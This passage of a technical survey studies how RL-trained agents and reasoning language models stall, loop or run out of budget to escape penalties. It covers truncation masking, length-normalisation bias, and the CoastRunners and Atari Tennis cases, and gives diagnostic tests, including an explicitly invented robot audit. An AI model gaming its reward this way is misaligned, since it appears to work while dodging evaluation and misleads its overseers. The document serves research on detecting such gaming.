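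In its main experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Adding masking raised this to 36%. Another change brought the score to 38%, the gradual penalty then raised it to 41%, and the complete method reached 50%. Each score is an average over 32 runs through the exam, so luck in sampling the answers is unlikely to explain a gain of six points. But the experiment added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

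Whether it is fairer to mask unfinished attempts or score them as wrong depends on q, the share of them that would have succeeded with a larger budget. If the group's success rate is m, the unfinished attempts would have had an average advantage of (q − m) divided by the standard deviation with that budget. Scoring them as wrong treats q as zero, while masking them treats q as equal to m, so masking is closer to the truth when q is more than half of m. In a group with a 25% success rate, that is when more than one in eight unfinished attempts would have succeeded.

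A designer can estimate q by letting a sample of unfinished attempts continue past the limit and grading them. The estimate will change during training. Even if the score for unfinished attempts is fair on average, there is still an incentive to run out of budget on a bad attempt.

### What experiments with masking found

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics in stages, raising the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000, 24,000 and finally 32,000. At each stage they compared masking unfinished attempts with giving them a negative reward, starting both runs from the same model.

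Masking clearly helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, which about 30% of attempts exceeded at first. It helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000, and did harm at 32,000. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after that last stage, when the model could use up to 32,000 or 64,000 tokens in the test. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems.

| Test | Masked, 32,000 | Penalised, 32,000 | Masked, 64,000 | Penalised, 64,000 |
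|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

Liu, Yang and colleagues say the difference arose because the model learned from the penalty to fit its reasoning into the budget. The AIME results are consistent with this, because the gap shrank when both models had more tokens. But those gaps were small to begin with. They estimate that sampling alone gives an AIME 2024 score a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a difference of 1.2 could be chance. The gap of about three points on the newer programming problems was just as large with 64,000 tokens, so a shortage of tokens cannot explain it.

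Other teams had reached different conclusions. According to Liu, Yang and colleagues, the developers of the Skywork-OR1 model saw no clear benefit from masking at 8,000 tokens, and the developers of the DeepCoder model suggested that masking helps a model use a longer budget after training. The results at 64,000 tokens are evidence against the DeepCoder suggestion, at least for the model tested.

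Liu, Liu and colleagues also examined the length of answers. They trained two versions of a model with 8 billion parameters, one of which had already been trained to follow instructions, at limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Masking improved accuracy substantially at 8,000 but had little benefit at 20,000. Compared with training without masking, it led to shorter answers at the 8,000 limit and longer ones at 20,000.

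They attribute the change in accuracy to the kind of attempt that ran out of tokens. At a limit of 20,000 tokens, unfinished attempts were mostly repetitive text that never ended. At 8,000, more of them were reasoning that needed more tokens. In the terms used above, q is close to zero at a high limit and may be well above half of m at a low one. This would also account for the results of Liu, Yang and colleagues.

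The shorter answers at 8,000 tokens are harder to explain. Masking removes a penalty on long attempts, so based on the advantages alone, answers should get longer at any limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues say that the low limit encourages concise responses, but the same limit applied without masking. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) got the expected result when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Masking produced the longest responses of the methods they compared, and the gradual penalty produced the shortest. They say masking probably had this effect because overlong responses no longer received a penalty. Their experiments used limits of about 3,000 and 8,000 tokens, so a low limit does not reliably make answers shorter under masking.

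Answers may grow longer under masking because the model is stalling to avoid the penalty for a hopeless attempt, or because it is no longer under pressure to cut sound reasoning short. Average length cannot distinguish between these explanations. If stalling is the cause, attempts already going badly will run to the limit more often, while other attempts will stay the same length.

A model that repeats itself until the budget runs out is not necessarily stalling, even though it resembles an agent repeating harmless actions. Liu, Liu and colleagues saw repetitive endings become more common in runs without masking. An unfinished attempt scored no better than a wrong answer in those runs, so the model was not repeating itself to escape a penalty. They suggest that penalising unfinished text makes the model worse at judging when to produce the end marker.

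With masking, the share of unfinished attempts that ended in repetition fell and stayed low. This is evidence against the idea that masking teaches models to loop until they reach the limit, but the share could also have fallen because the limit cut off more sound reasoning. Measuring repetitive endings as a share of all attempts would distinguish these explanations.

### Choosing the size of the budget

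A low limit can be useful even if it truncates many attempts at first. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a model with an 8,000-token limit, and its AIME 2025 score fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. After further training with a 16,000-token limit, the score rose to 56.7%, while a model trained at 16,000 from the start levelled off at 51.8%. The average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 during the first stage, and they suspect that this stage taught the model to reason more compactly. Making the first stage longer helped little.

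Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, used a much lower limit of 3,500 tokens with models that could already reason well. They discarded every attempt that was wrong or over the limit and trained the model to imitate the rest. Over five mathematics tests, the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank by about 70%, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%.

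This method ignores both wrong answers and unfinished attempts, so the model has no penalty to avoid by running out of budget. However, the model also learns nothing from its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues chose the method for models that only needed to become more concise, and it may work less well for a model that is still learning to solve the problems.

Zhao and colleagues compared the method with ThinkPrune, an earlier method that scores attempts over the limit as wrong and calculates advantages within a group. The two models trained with ThinkPrune gave longer answers on average and were about three percentage points less accurate. They think this is partly because ThinkPrune penalises answers that would have been right if they had been slightly shorter, the objection *DAPO* raised. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that penalty.

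The training limit need not match the answer length the designer eventually wants. On the 2025 AIME, the larger model's answers averaged 4,039 tokens, more than the training limit, and its accuracy was slightly higher than before training. Training with a limit of 3,000 tokens reduced accuracy a little, while a limit of 4,000 gave the best results but took the most computing.

### Turn limits for agents

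An agent that uses tools can run out of turns as well as tokens. Each turn takes it to a new state through an action such as searching, looking at part of an image or testing some code. The agent can therefore easily use up turns without making progress, and some of its actions will look like careful work.

Mini-o3, a model that searches images by zooming in on parts of them, introduced over-turn masking, which leaves attempts that reach the turn limit out of the training update. *Video-o3* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopted it for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long videos. The model first receives an overview of the video, then retrieves closer views of particular clips until it answers. In training it could take at most six turns.

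Zeng and colleagues also reduced the bonus for a right answer whenever the model used more tool calls than a reference number for that question. Without this reduction, the number of turns grew out of control, and the model often reached the limit in tests without answering. Accuracy on four tests fell by between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points. Masking may have contributed to the growth, because it removed the penalty for taking too many turns. But Zeng and colleagues used masking both with and without the reduction, so the comparison cannot show how much masking added. The rest of the bonus, which rewarded the model for finding the right clips, may also have encouraged more searching.

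The reduction applies only to the bonus for a right answer, so using more turns does not lower the reward for an attempt that is heading for a wrong answer. With masking, that attempt can also avoid the wrong answer's negative advantage by reaching the limit.

Extra turns helped the finished model. Zeng and colleagues tested it with limits of two, four and eight turns, and accuracy rose at each step on all four tests they used. On MLVU it rose from 67.4% to 69.5% and then 72.1%, but on LVBench it rose only from 46.8% to 47.6%. When the model reached the limit, it received an instruction to answer at once, so every attempt ended in an answer. These gains are good evidence that many of the later turns were useful, although a model trained to search over several turns may do badly with two simply because it has to answer earlier than it learned to.

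A model can repeat actions up to the turn limit for reasons other than escaping a penalty. *PixelEyes* (2026), a paper on another image-search model, describes a model trained on recorded attempts from Mini-o3's data. That model fell into loops, cropping the same or overlapping regions until its turns ran out, and its score on a hard visual search test dropped from 34.91 to 24.52. It had been trained only to imitate examples, with no rewards or penalties, so it could not have learned to loop as a way of avoiding a penalty. A model can therefore already have the habit when reinforcement learning begins. Before the first update, a designer should measure how often the model runs out of turns, and compare later figures with that.

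Coding agents raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained in two phases, the second with DAPO's algorithm. The share of problems it solved in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, rose from 11% to 39%. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports 42.2% for a smaller agent trained only by reinforcement learning.

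The *DeepSWE Preview* page describes masking any attempt that fills the model's context (the text it can take in at once), reaches the maximum number of steps or runs for more than 20 minutes. An attempt may time out because a server is slow, and penalising the agent for that would add noise. But an agent can also fill its context by printing long files, or use up its steps by rerunning the same test. If it is likely to submit a faulty repair, any of these endings gives it zero instead of a negative advantage. The agent's SWE-bench score reflects the whole training method, so it does not show whether the agent learned to stall in this way.

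One remedy is to make every attempt end in something the code can grade. When the model in *InSight-o3* (2025) reaches its limit on visual searches, it receives a message that it cannot search again and must give its final answer in that turn. In training, this turns a truncation into a termination, and a wrong answer is scored the same whether it comes early or at the limit. The model may have to guess, though, unless the designer also offers some reward for admitting failure.

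If an agent changes files or settings, the code can grade the state the agent leaves behind, as Ma and colleagues' environment does. For example, it can run the tests on a coding agent's repair even if the agent never declared the repair finished. Partial work can then earn credit, and an agent that does nothing fails just as it would if it submitted a bad repair.

Where masking is still necessary, the designer can limit it to endings the agent cannot cause, such as a crashed server. This requires the training code to record why each attempt ended, because a single label for every timeout would not distinguish a crashed server from an agent that reran the same test for 20 minutes.

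## How the training algorithm weakens a late penalty

Suppose the code grades every attempt, a wrong answer scores −1 however long it is, and γ is 1. Putting off a wrong answer then doesn't raise the return. But training increases the return only indirectly, by sampling some attempts and computing an *update*, a small change in how likely each token is. The formula for the update may give a penalty less weight in a long attempt than in a short one. The model can then drift towards long failures, and a designer who looks only at the rewards will not find the cause. This is not stalling in the strict sense, because long failures score no better than short ones.

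### Dividing a penalty by the length of the answer

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but it averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over the group. The weight on a single token is therefore

weight = advantage / number of tokens in the attempt

When a quarter of the group succeeds, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm divides this by the answer's length, so each token gets a weight of −0.00058 in a 1,000-token wrong answer and −0.000058 in a 10,000-token one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this division makes a model favour shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

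*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) objects that a longer answer also has more tokens to penalise, so the total penalty need not shrink. That is true, but a model may commit to a long or short answer in only a few tokens. Suppose one early token determines whether the model gives a right answer of 2,000 tokens (25% probability), a wrong one of 1,000 (37.5%) or a wrong one of 10,000 (37.5%). For that token alone, an average GRPO update takes probability away from the short wrong answer and gives about 92% of it to the right answer. The other 8% goes to the long wrong answer, which becomes more likely despite its negative advantage. If the divisor is the same for every attempt, both wrong answers lose probability equally.

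Liu, Chen and colleagues support their correction by deriving the update from the objective. To increase the expected reward, the update for each attempt should be

sum over tokens of (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes the token more likely)

The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the current token. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because a model cannot make every possible next token more likely at once. The group's mean reward serves as the baseline, apart from a constant factor that the learning rate absorbs. The derivation includes neither the length of the attempt nor the group's standard deviation, so the corrected method, Dr. GRPO, stops dividing by them and divides by a constant instead, such as the token budget.

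The problem is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO for language models, and all of them divided the loss by the length of the response, although PPO's objective doesn't. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where the code averages the loss over fixed-length blocks of text, so the divisor is constant.

### The measured length of wrong answers

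Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. They kept growing under GRPO after the improvement had slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Training with Dr. GRPO also produced substantially shorter wrong answers on five mathematics tests. Dr. GRPO also treats the standard deviation differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

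They also measured answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose growing answers had prompted much of the interest in the subject, and from its base model. The average wrong answer grew from 1,039 characters to 8,206 during training, and the average right answer from 621 to 4,965. Wrong answers were therefore about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after training. If dividing by length had been the main cause, that ratio should have risen. Liu, Chen and colleagues think wrong answers are longer because they come more often from hard questions. The mix of questions behind the wrong answers also changed as the model improved, so these averages are weak evidence either way.

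*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a method resembling GRPO produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained on right answers alone.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) provides a more informative comparison. With averaging over each answer separately, a base model with 1.7 billion parameters came to write wrong answers that were much longer than its right ones, and its training was unstable. A similar-sized model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's output trained stably with the same averaging. Early in training, the standard deviation of answer lengths within a question was 110% of the mean for the base model and only 45% for the other. This fits the proposed mechanism, since dividing by length changes nothing if every answer to a question has the same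 length.

Other 2026 results suggest a smaller effect. *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers to simple arithmetic word problems grew from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while right answers stayed at 212. This covers only 100 questions, some of which the model got right, so the 14-token rise could be chance. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It describes a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the likelihood of whole answers rather than single tokens before and after an update. In GSPO, right answers contribute more to each update than wrong ones, and the bias makes answers shorter.

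Dividing by length can also push a model strongly towards short answers. *Thinkless* (2025) describes a model that begins each answer with a token selecting either long reasoning or a brief reply. Under ordinary GRPO, the token received much weaker updates from long answers, and the model almost stopped choosing long reasoning within 120 updates. Dividing by length weakens a late reward as much as a late penalty, so it should lengthen answers mainly where the long ones are usually wrong.

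### How advantage estimation fades a final penalty

PPO can weaken a late penalty in another way, because it trains a value estimate v alongside the policy. At each token it calculates the prediction error δ, as the actor-critic models of avoidance do after each step. A token's advantage then combines its own prediction error with the later ones:

advantage = δ₀ + (γλ)·δ₁ + (γλ)²·δ₂ + …

The decay parameter λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the calculation relies on the actual outcome rather than the value estimate. If the estimate stays flat until the answer ends and the penalty arrives, every prediction error except the last is zero. A token k steps before the end then receives only (γλ)ᵏ of the penalty. The table gives this share for γ = 1.

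| λ | 10 tokens earlier | 100 tokens earlier | 1,000 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The return still counts the penalty in full, although the numbers look like discounting. The fading also does little harm if the value estimate is good. For example, a model with an even chance of scoring +1 or −1 has a value estimate of 0. If it makes a mistake that cuts its chance of success to 10%, the estimate drops at once to −0.8. The token where the mistake occurs gets a prediction error of −0.8 whatever λ is, and if the model then fails, only the remaining −0.2 has to travel back from the end. *TPPO* (2026) describes the extreme case, λ = 0, in which each token before the last gets only the change in value that it caused.

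The late penalty is weakened when the value estimate doesn't reflect the mistake. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) points out that the value estimate is usually also trained with λ = 0.95, so the final result hardly affects its predictions for early tokens. GRPO and most other current methods for language models have no value estimate, so this mechanism mainly concerns designers who use PPO or a similar method.

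### The argument that negative rewards lengthen answers

Fatemi and colleagues combine the fading with the division by length. They assume that γ is 1, that the only reward r comes on the last token, that the code averages the loss (the number each update reduces) over the T tokens of an answer, and that the value estimate changes by at most a small amount ε from one token to the next. Let R be the prediction error on the last token, with the same sign as r. For a long answer, the average loss is then proportional to

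−R / (T(1−λ)), with an error of up to about ε/(1−λ), if λ is below 1

−R, with an error of up to about εT/2, if λ is 1

With R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, the main term is 0.01 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. The faded penalties add up to 20 times R in both answers, and the main term is smaller for the longer one because this total is divided by T. With λ = 1, the main term is 0.5 at any length. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO with λ below 1 favours longer answers when rewards are negative and shorter ones when they are positive.

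They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer scored −0.5, yet during training the answers grew longer as the loss fell. An attempt with no final answer would have scored −1, so the model had nothing to gain by running out of its 20,000 tokens. This is good evidence that answers can lengthen without any improvement in the reward. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because the code divides the loss by length, so the loss will tend to fall when answers grow for any reason. Repeating the run with a constant divisor would test whether dividing by length causes the growth.

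The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. The penalty is sure to outweigh the error only if ε is smaller than |R|/T, which is 0.00005 for R = −0.5 and 10,000 tokens. If every answer scores −0.5, R becomes zero once the value estimate reaches −0.5, and the pressure disappears. Fatemi and colleagues reply that training also penalises large changes to the value estimate, which keeps it between zero and the true value, so R stays negative.

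Yuan and colleagues saw the opposite result when the value estimate was poor. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics using PPO with λ = 0.95, and its answers became much shorter and scored only 5.6% on AIME. They had started the value estimate from a reward model, which gave low scores to unfinished answers. The estimate therefore rose as each answer got longer, which gave early tokens unjustified positive advantages. They prevented the collapse in length by training the value estimate before training the policy. Errors in the value estimate can evidently matter more than the sign of the reward.

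Fatemi and colleagues give a separate argument for GRPO. A negative advantage makes the end marker less likely at the point where a wrong answer stopped, which encourages the model to continue. But the same update also makes all the earlier tokens in that answer less likely, and at each of those the model had continued, so the change to the end marker alone doesn't determine how length changes. On four unsolvable problems, GRPO did not lengthen answers. Every advantage was zero, which left only a penalty for departing from the original model, and under that penalty the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

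### Corrections and what they cost

Dividing by a constant gives every token of a wrong answer the same weight, however long the answer is. *DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which weights all tokens within a group equally, but one long answer still reduces the weight of every token in the group. If seven attempts take 1,000 tokens each and the eighth takes 10,000 instead of 1,000, every token in the group gets 47% of the weight it would otherwise have.

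Both corrections make training noisier. He and colleagues found that the random variation in an answer's contribution to the update grows in proportion to the answer's length, and that dividing by length dampens this variation. By their formulas, a group with one answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000 has about 1.7 times as much noise, relative to the size of the update, under either correction as it does when dividing by length. They compared the three divisors with everything else equal. The table gives the percentage of problems that the best version of each model solved.

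| Divisor | Countdown, 3 billion parameters | Countdown, 7 billion | Mathematics, 3 billion | Mathematics, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each answer | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| All tokens | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Constant | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |

On Countdown, the constant divisor lowered scores by three to four points, while on mathematics the differences were too small to guide a choice. In most settings, models solved more problems when trained with a divisor that He and colleagues propose and call unbiased. But their proof treats the length of an answer as unrelated to its content. In the version they recommend for general use, a token in a 10,000-token answer still gets a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer to the same question, which leaves long failures with an advantage.

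The better choice may depend on the starting model. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens worked better for their base model, while averaging over each answer worked better in most tests of the instruction-trained version. The correction probably helps more when training starts from a base model, whose answers may vary widely in length.

Correcting the divisor doesn't guarantee short answers. Nohara and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with averaging over all tokens, but its answers on AIME 2024 still exceeded 12,000 tokens, and 19.5% of them were right. Adding an explicit length penalty shortened the answers to about 6,600 tokens and raised the score to 24.7%. When the researchers instead trained on only the eight shortest of every 16 attempts, answers became longer than without this filter. They suspect that the model never learned from its long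 wrong answers because the filter had removed them.

Setting λ to 1 would stop the penalty from fading, but it makes the advantages noisier. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the value estimate and varied it for the policy. The model scored 41.3% on AIME with a policy λ of 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. Raising the policy's λ from 0.95 to 0.99 did not measurably lower the score, and it increases the share of a penalty that reaches a token 100 steps back from 0.6% to 37%. Tokens thousands of steps back still depend on a good value estimate.

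With λ = 1 throughout, Fatemi and colleagues saw the targets for the value estimate grow exponentially after about 100 steps on unsolvable problems. On solvable problems, answers got shorter, but much more slowly than with λ = 0.95. However, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that λ = 1 worked well without much tuning, and *TPPO* uses it in its main experiments.

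A designer can also change the training problems instead of the algorithm. Fatemi and colleagues continued training two reasoning models on just eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. Averaged over four tests, answer length fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 for the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the larger one, though Fatemi and colleagues chose which versions to report partly for their short answers. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because scores rose on a general science test. Both models lost between one and three percentage points on each of the three mathematics tests.

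## Recognising stalling in a trained agent

An agent that keeps running out of time may be waiting because waiting scores better, but it may also be collecting a repeated reward or be stuck. All three have been recorded, and in some well-known examples the agent never finishes for reasons unrelated to a penalty.

### Recorded cases

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, released a collection of Atari 2600 games for testing learning algorithms. They included an option to end an episode after a set number of frames, because a few games might otherwise never end. Their example was Tennis, where an agent could play for ever by refusing to serve. This would let the agent avoid losing points, since it loses none while the ball is out of play. They foresaw this behaviour but did not report an agent learning it.

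In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, a baseline that took no action scored better than the learning algorithms, because refusing to play brought no negative reward. The trained agents had missed a stalling policy that would have raised their scores. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, say that later agents learn not to serve in Tennis, because random play there brings much more negative reward than positive. They add that agents learn this even when episodes have a time cap. The cap ends the wait with a score of zero, which is still better than losing.

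Toromanoff and colleagues also observed an agent that had no penalty to avoid. In Bank Heist, it discovered that bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and it took the same bonus again and again until time ran out. Its score in the game was poor, but the loop may have done relatively better in training, which limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so that a large bonus counted no more than a small one. Agents fell into very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

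OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes another agent observed collecting a repeated reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. Finishing the race carried no penalty, so the agent was not circling to put one off.

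People can create the same problem when they give the rewards themselves. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents whose trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. In two of the earlier experiments they examined, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative. An agent may then find a loop with a positive total reward, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. At γ = 1, repeating the loop adds reward without limit, so the total eventually exceeds any reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, a circuit that earns 0.5 a step still has a return of 50.

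Knox and Stone modelled each of 19 trainers' rewards on a task where a car must rock between two hills to reach the top of one, then trained new agents on these models. At γ = 1, the agents under all 19 models eventually missed the goal in every 400-step episode. The five agents that Knox and Stone watched were all going round in circuits. In another experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot to cross a grid, and 35 of the resulting reward models contained a circuit with positive total reward, which would trap an agent at γ = 1. Knox and Stone predicted this trap for most of those models but did not observe it, because the robots had trained with lower discount factors.

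The agent in Mohan's *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) is harder to classify. It learned simulated tennis with γ = 0.99 and rewards of about +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and +0.05 for each shot that kept a rally going. During development, matches often reached the 750-step cap while the agent played what Mohan calls "endless defensive loops". In response, Mohan added a penalty for unfinished matches and made several other changes. The final agent won 98.2% of 500 matches against an evenly matched opponent, but still played defensive lobs for over 60% of its rally shots.

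At the simulator's basic probabilities, a lob wins the point 6% of the time, loses it 5% of the time and otherwise continues the rally. A player who only lobs collects about 0.40 per point for keeping the rally going, and only a net 0.09 from winning and losing. This suggests that the player lobs to collect the repeated reward, though lobbing also puts off a possible loss and wins slightly more points than it loses. Mohan's observations cannot separate these explanations, because several settings changed together.

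### How episodes end

A designer can start by plotting episode lengths from ordinary training logs, separately for successes, failures and timeouts. When an agent learns to escape a penalty by stalling, timeouts replace failures, and a cluster of episodes grows at the time limit. The average return should also rise, which there is no reason to expect if a fault is causing the timeouts. Knox and Stone saw this rise with all 19 reward models, where the return per episode was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, although the car no longer reached the goal.

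Some timeouts are caused by the environment. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an emulator bug could freeze BattleZone, after which even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. Many Atari games also wait for the player to press a particular button, and an agent that has not learned to press it can sit idle for a long time. To check for such faults, the designer can run a scripted policy from the stuck position and see whether the episode can still progress.

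The length of an episode is weak evidence of why it ran long. When Mohan trained an agent with a simpler algorithm, its matches lasted 521 steps on average and it lost 99 out of 100. The final agent's matches against the same opponent lasted 537 steps, and it won all 50.

Comparing the lengths of successful and failed runs can mislead too. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, also found longer failures for all 19 agents on a set of 500 software bugs. But the result reversed when they compared runs on the same bug. On the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Hard bugs take more steps and cause more failures, so failed runs look longer when easy and hard tasks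 are plotted together.

Their comparison within each bug also has a weakness, because the successful runs may come from better agents. A designer can avoid both problems by running one agent many times on the same task.

### Making the agent act

The designer can also test whether waiting earns a higher return than setting off. In half of the episodes where the robot waits at the top of the ramp, a script makes it set off, and in the other half it carries on as usual. If setting off earns the higher return, the reward does not justify the wait. The robot may be stuck, or its value estimate may date from when it drove less well. If waiting earns the higher return, the robot has an incentive to stall, although it may be waiting for another reason.

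The same experiment can also show whether waiting helps. The script randomly assigns each episode a delay of 5 or 50 steps before the robot sets off. If the robot succeeds more often after 50 steps, waiting gives it information or improves its odds in some other way. If the robot chose when to set off, it might wait longer at steeper ramps, which would bias the comparison.

Some agents have good reason to wait. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model agents that start slow processes, predict how long the processes will take, and sleep for that long instead of checking repeatedly. If the designer wakes such an agent early, the result is not ready, but the agent gains nothing by sleeping long after the result has arrived.

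### Changing one setting at a time

The strongest evidence of stalling comes from changing the reward or timing rules and checking whether the agent's waiting changes by the amount the calculation predicts. A trained policy cannot respond to a new penalty without further training, so the designer continues training copies of the same saved agent, one under each new setting and one under the original setting for comparison.

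The table gives the expected change in waiting under each explanation.

| Change | Postponing a penalty | Escaping a penalty | Collecting a repeated reward | Stuck for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower P | less | less | none | none |
| Raise γ to 1 | less | little or none | same or more | none |
| Lengthen T | little or none | less, if waiting has a step cost | same or more | as many timeouts, each lasting longer |
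| Raise c | less | less | less | possibly less |

The penalty P is the most informative setting to change, because an agent that is collecting a reward or is stuck has no reason to respond to the change. But the robot can discover the change only by trying the ramp again, so some training episodes must make it set off.

Varying the discount factor γ can show whether an agent is stalling to postpone a penalty or to keep collecting a repeated reward. Knox and Stone's first experiment is a good model for this test because it varied only γ and kept each reward model fixed. The agents did worse at the task as γ rose, as the positive-circuit explanation predicts. Agents that were postponing a penalty would have become more willing to act.

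The step penalty is less useful for diagnosis because it discourages wasted steps whatever their cause. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that repeat tool calls, largely because shortening their history removes the record of earlier calls. When they penalised each repeat during reinforcement learning, the share of tasks with a repeat fell from 57.3% to 15.0%. A designer who had tried only that change might have wrongly concluded that the model was stalling.

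If the agent can see how much time is left, the designer can test the effect of T without further training by placing the robot at the top of the ramp with different amounts of time showing. In the standard case, with γ = 0.99 and a step cost of 0.1, waiting out the last 50 steps returns −3.95, just better than the −4 from setting off, while waiting out the last 51 returns −4.01. The robot should set off when it has at least 51 steps left and wait when it has fewer. A trained network will probably not switch so sharply, but if waiting becomes much more common below about 50 steps, that would be hard to explain as a fault. The queueing car that Pardo and colleagues trained changed its behaviour with the time left in this way.

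### Making failure harmless

A robot that waits because of a penalty should go when failure is harmless. The designer can test this with a safe version of the task that is as difficult as the original and differs only in the risk. For example, the designer could keep the crate from falling by strapping it to the robot, and include strapped crates in training so that the robot learns what the strap means. A flat ramp is a less reliable test because it is also easier to drive down, so a robot with a steering fault might start moving too.

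With a language model, the designer could mark some questions as having no penalty for a wrong answer, and train the model on questions with and without the mark. If the model runs out of budget less often on marked questions than on unmarked ones of the same difficulty, the penalty was probably causing some of the timeouts.

### Searching for repetition

Truncated attempts are worth searching for repeated text and actions. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. For agents that use tools, Chen and colleagues count a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result.

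Chen and colleagues' rule can flag reasonable waiting. If an agent checks twice on a slow job and gets the reply "still running" both times, the second check counts as a loop. The rule can also miss stalling, because an agent may use up its turns by opening a different irrelevant file each time. A repetition count shows how the agent spent its time, but the designer needs the other tests to find out why.

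### An invented audit

In this invented example, robots A and B both start at the top of a ramp, with R = P = 10, γ = 0.99, a step cost of 0.01 and a limit of 100 steps. The ramps come in five equally common grades. When they set off, both robots succeed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, from the steepest grade to the gentlest. In 1,000 test episodes, each robot times out 400 times, almost always on the two steepest grades.

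Waiting out an episode returns −0.63. Setting off returns −8 on the steepest grade, −4 on the next, and zero or more on the others. A robot that maximises its return should therefore wait on exactly the two steepest grades, and both robots fit this prediction. But a steering fault might also appear mainly on steep ramps.

The designer first makes the robots set off at different times. On the second-steepest grade, they succeed in 30% of attempts after waiting 5 steps and 31% after waiting 50, so waiting does not improve their chances. The designer then continues training copies of each robot under changed settings, making them set off in a tenth of the practice episodes. The table gives the share of test episodes that time out.

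| Setting | Predicted for a stalling robot | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| P = 3 | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| P = 20 | 60% | 57% | 41% |
| γ = 1 | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| c = 0.1 | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Crate strapped on | 0% | 2% | 38% |

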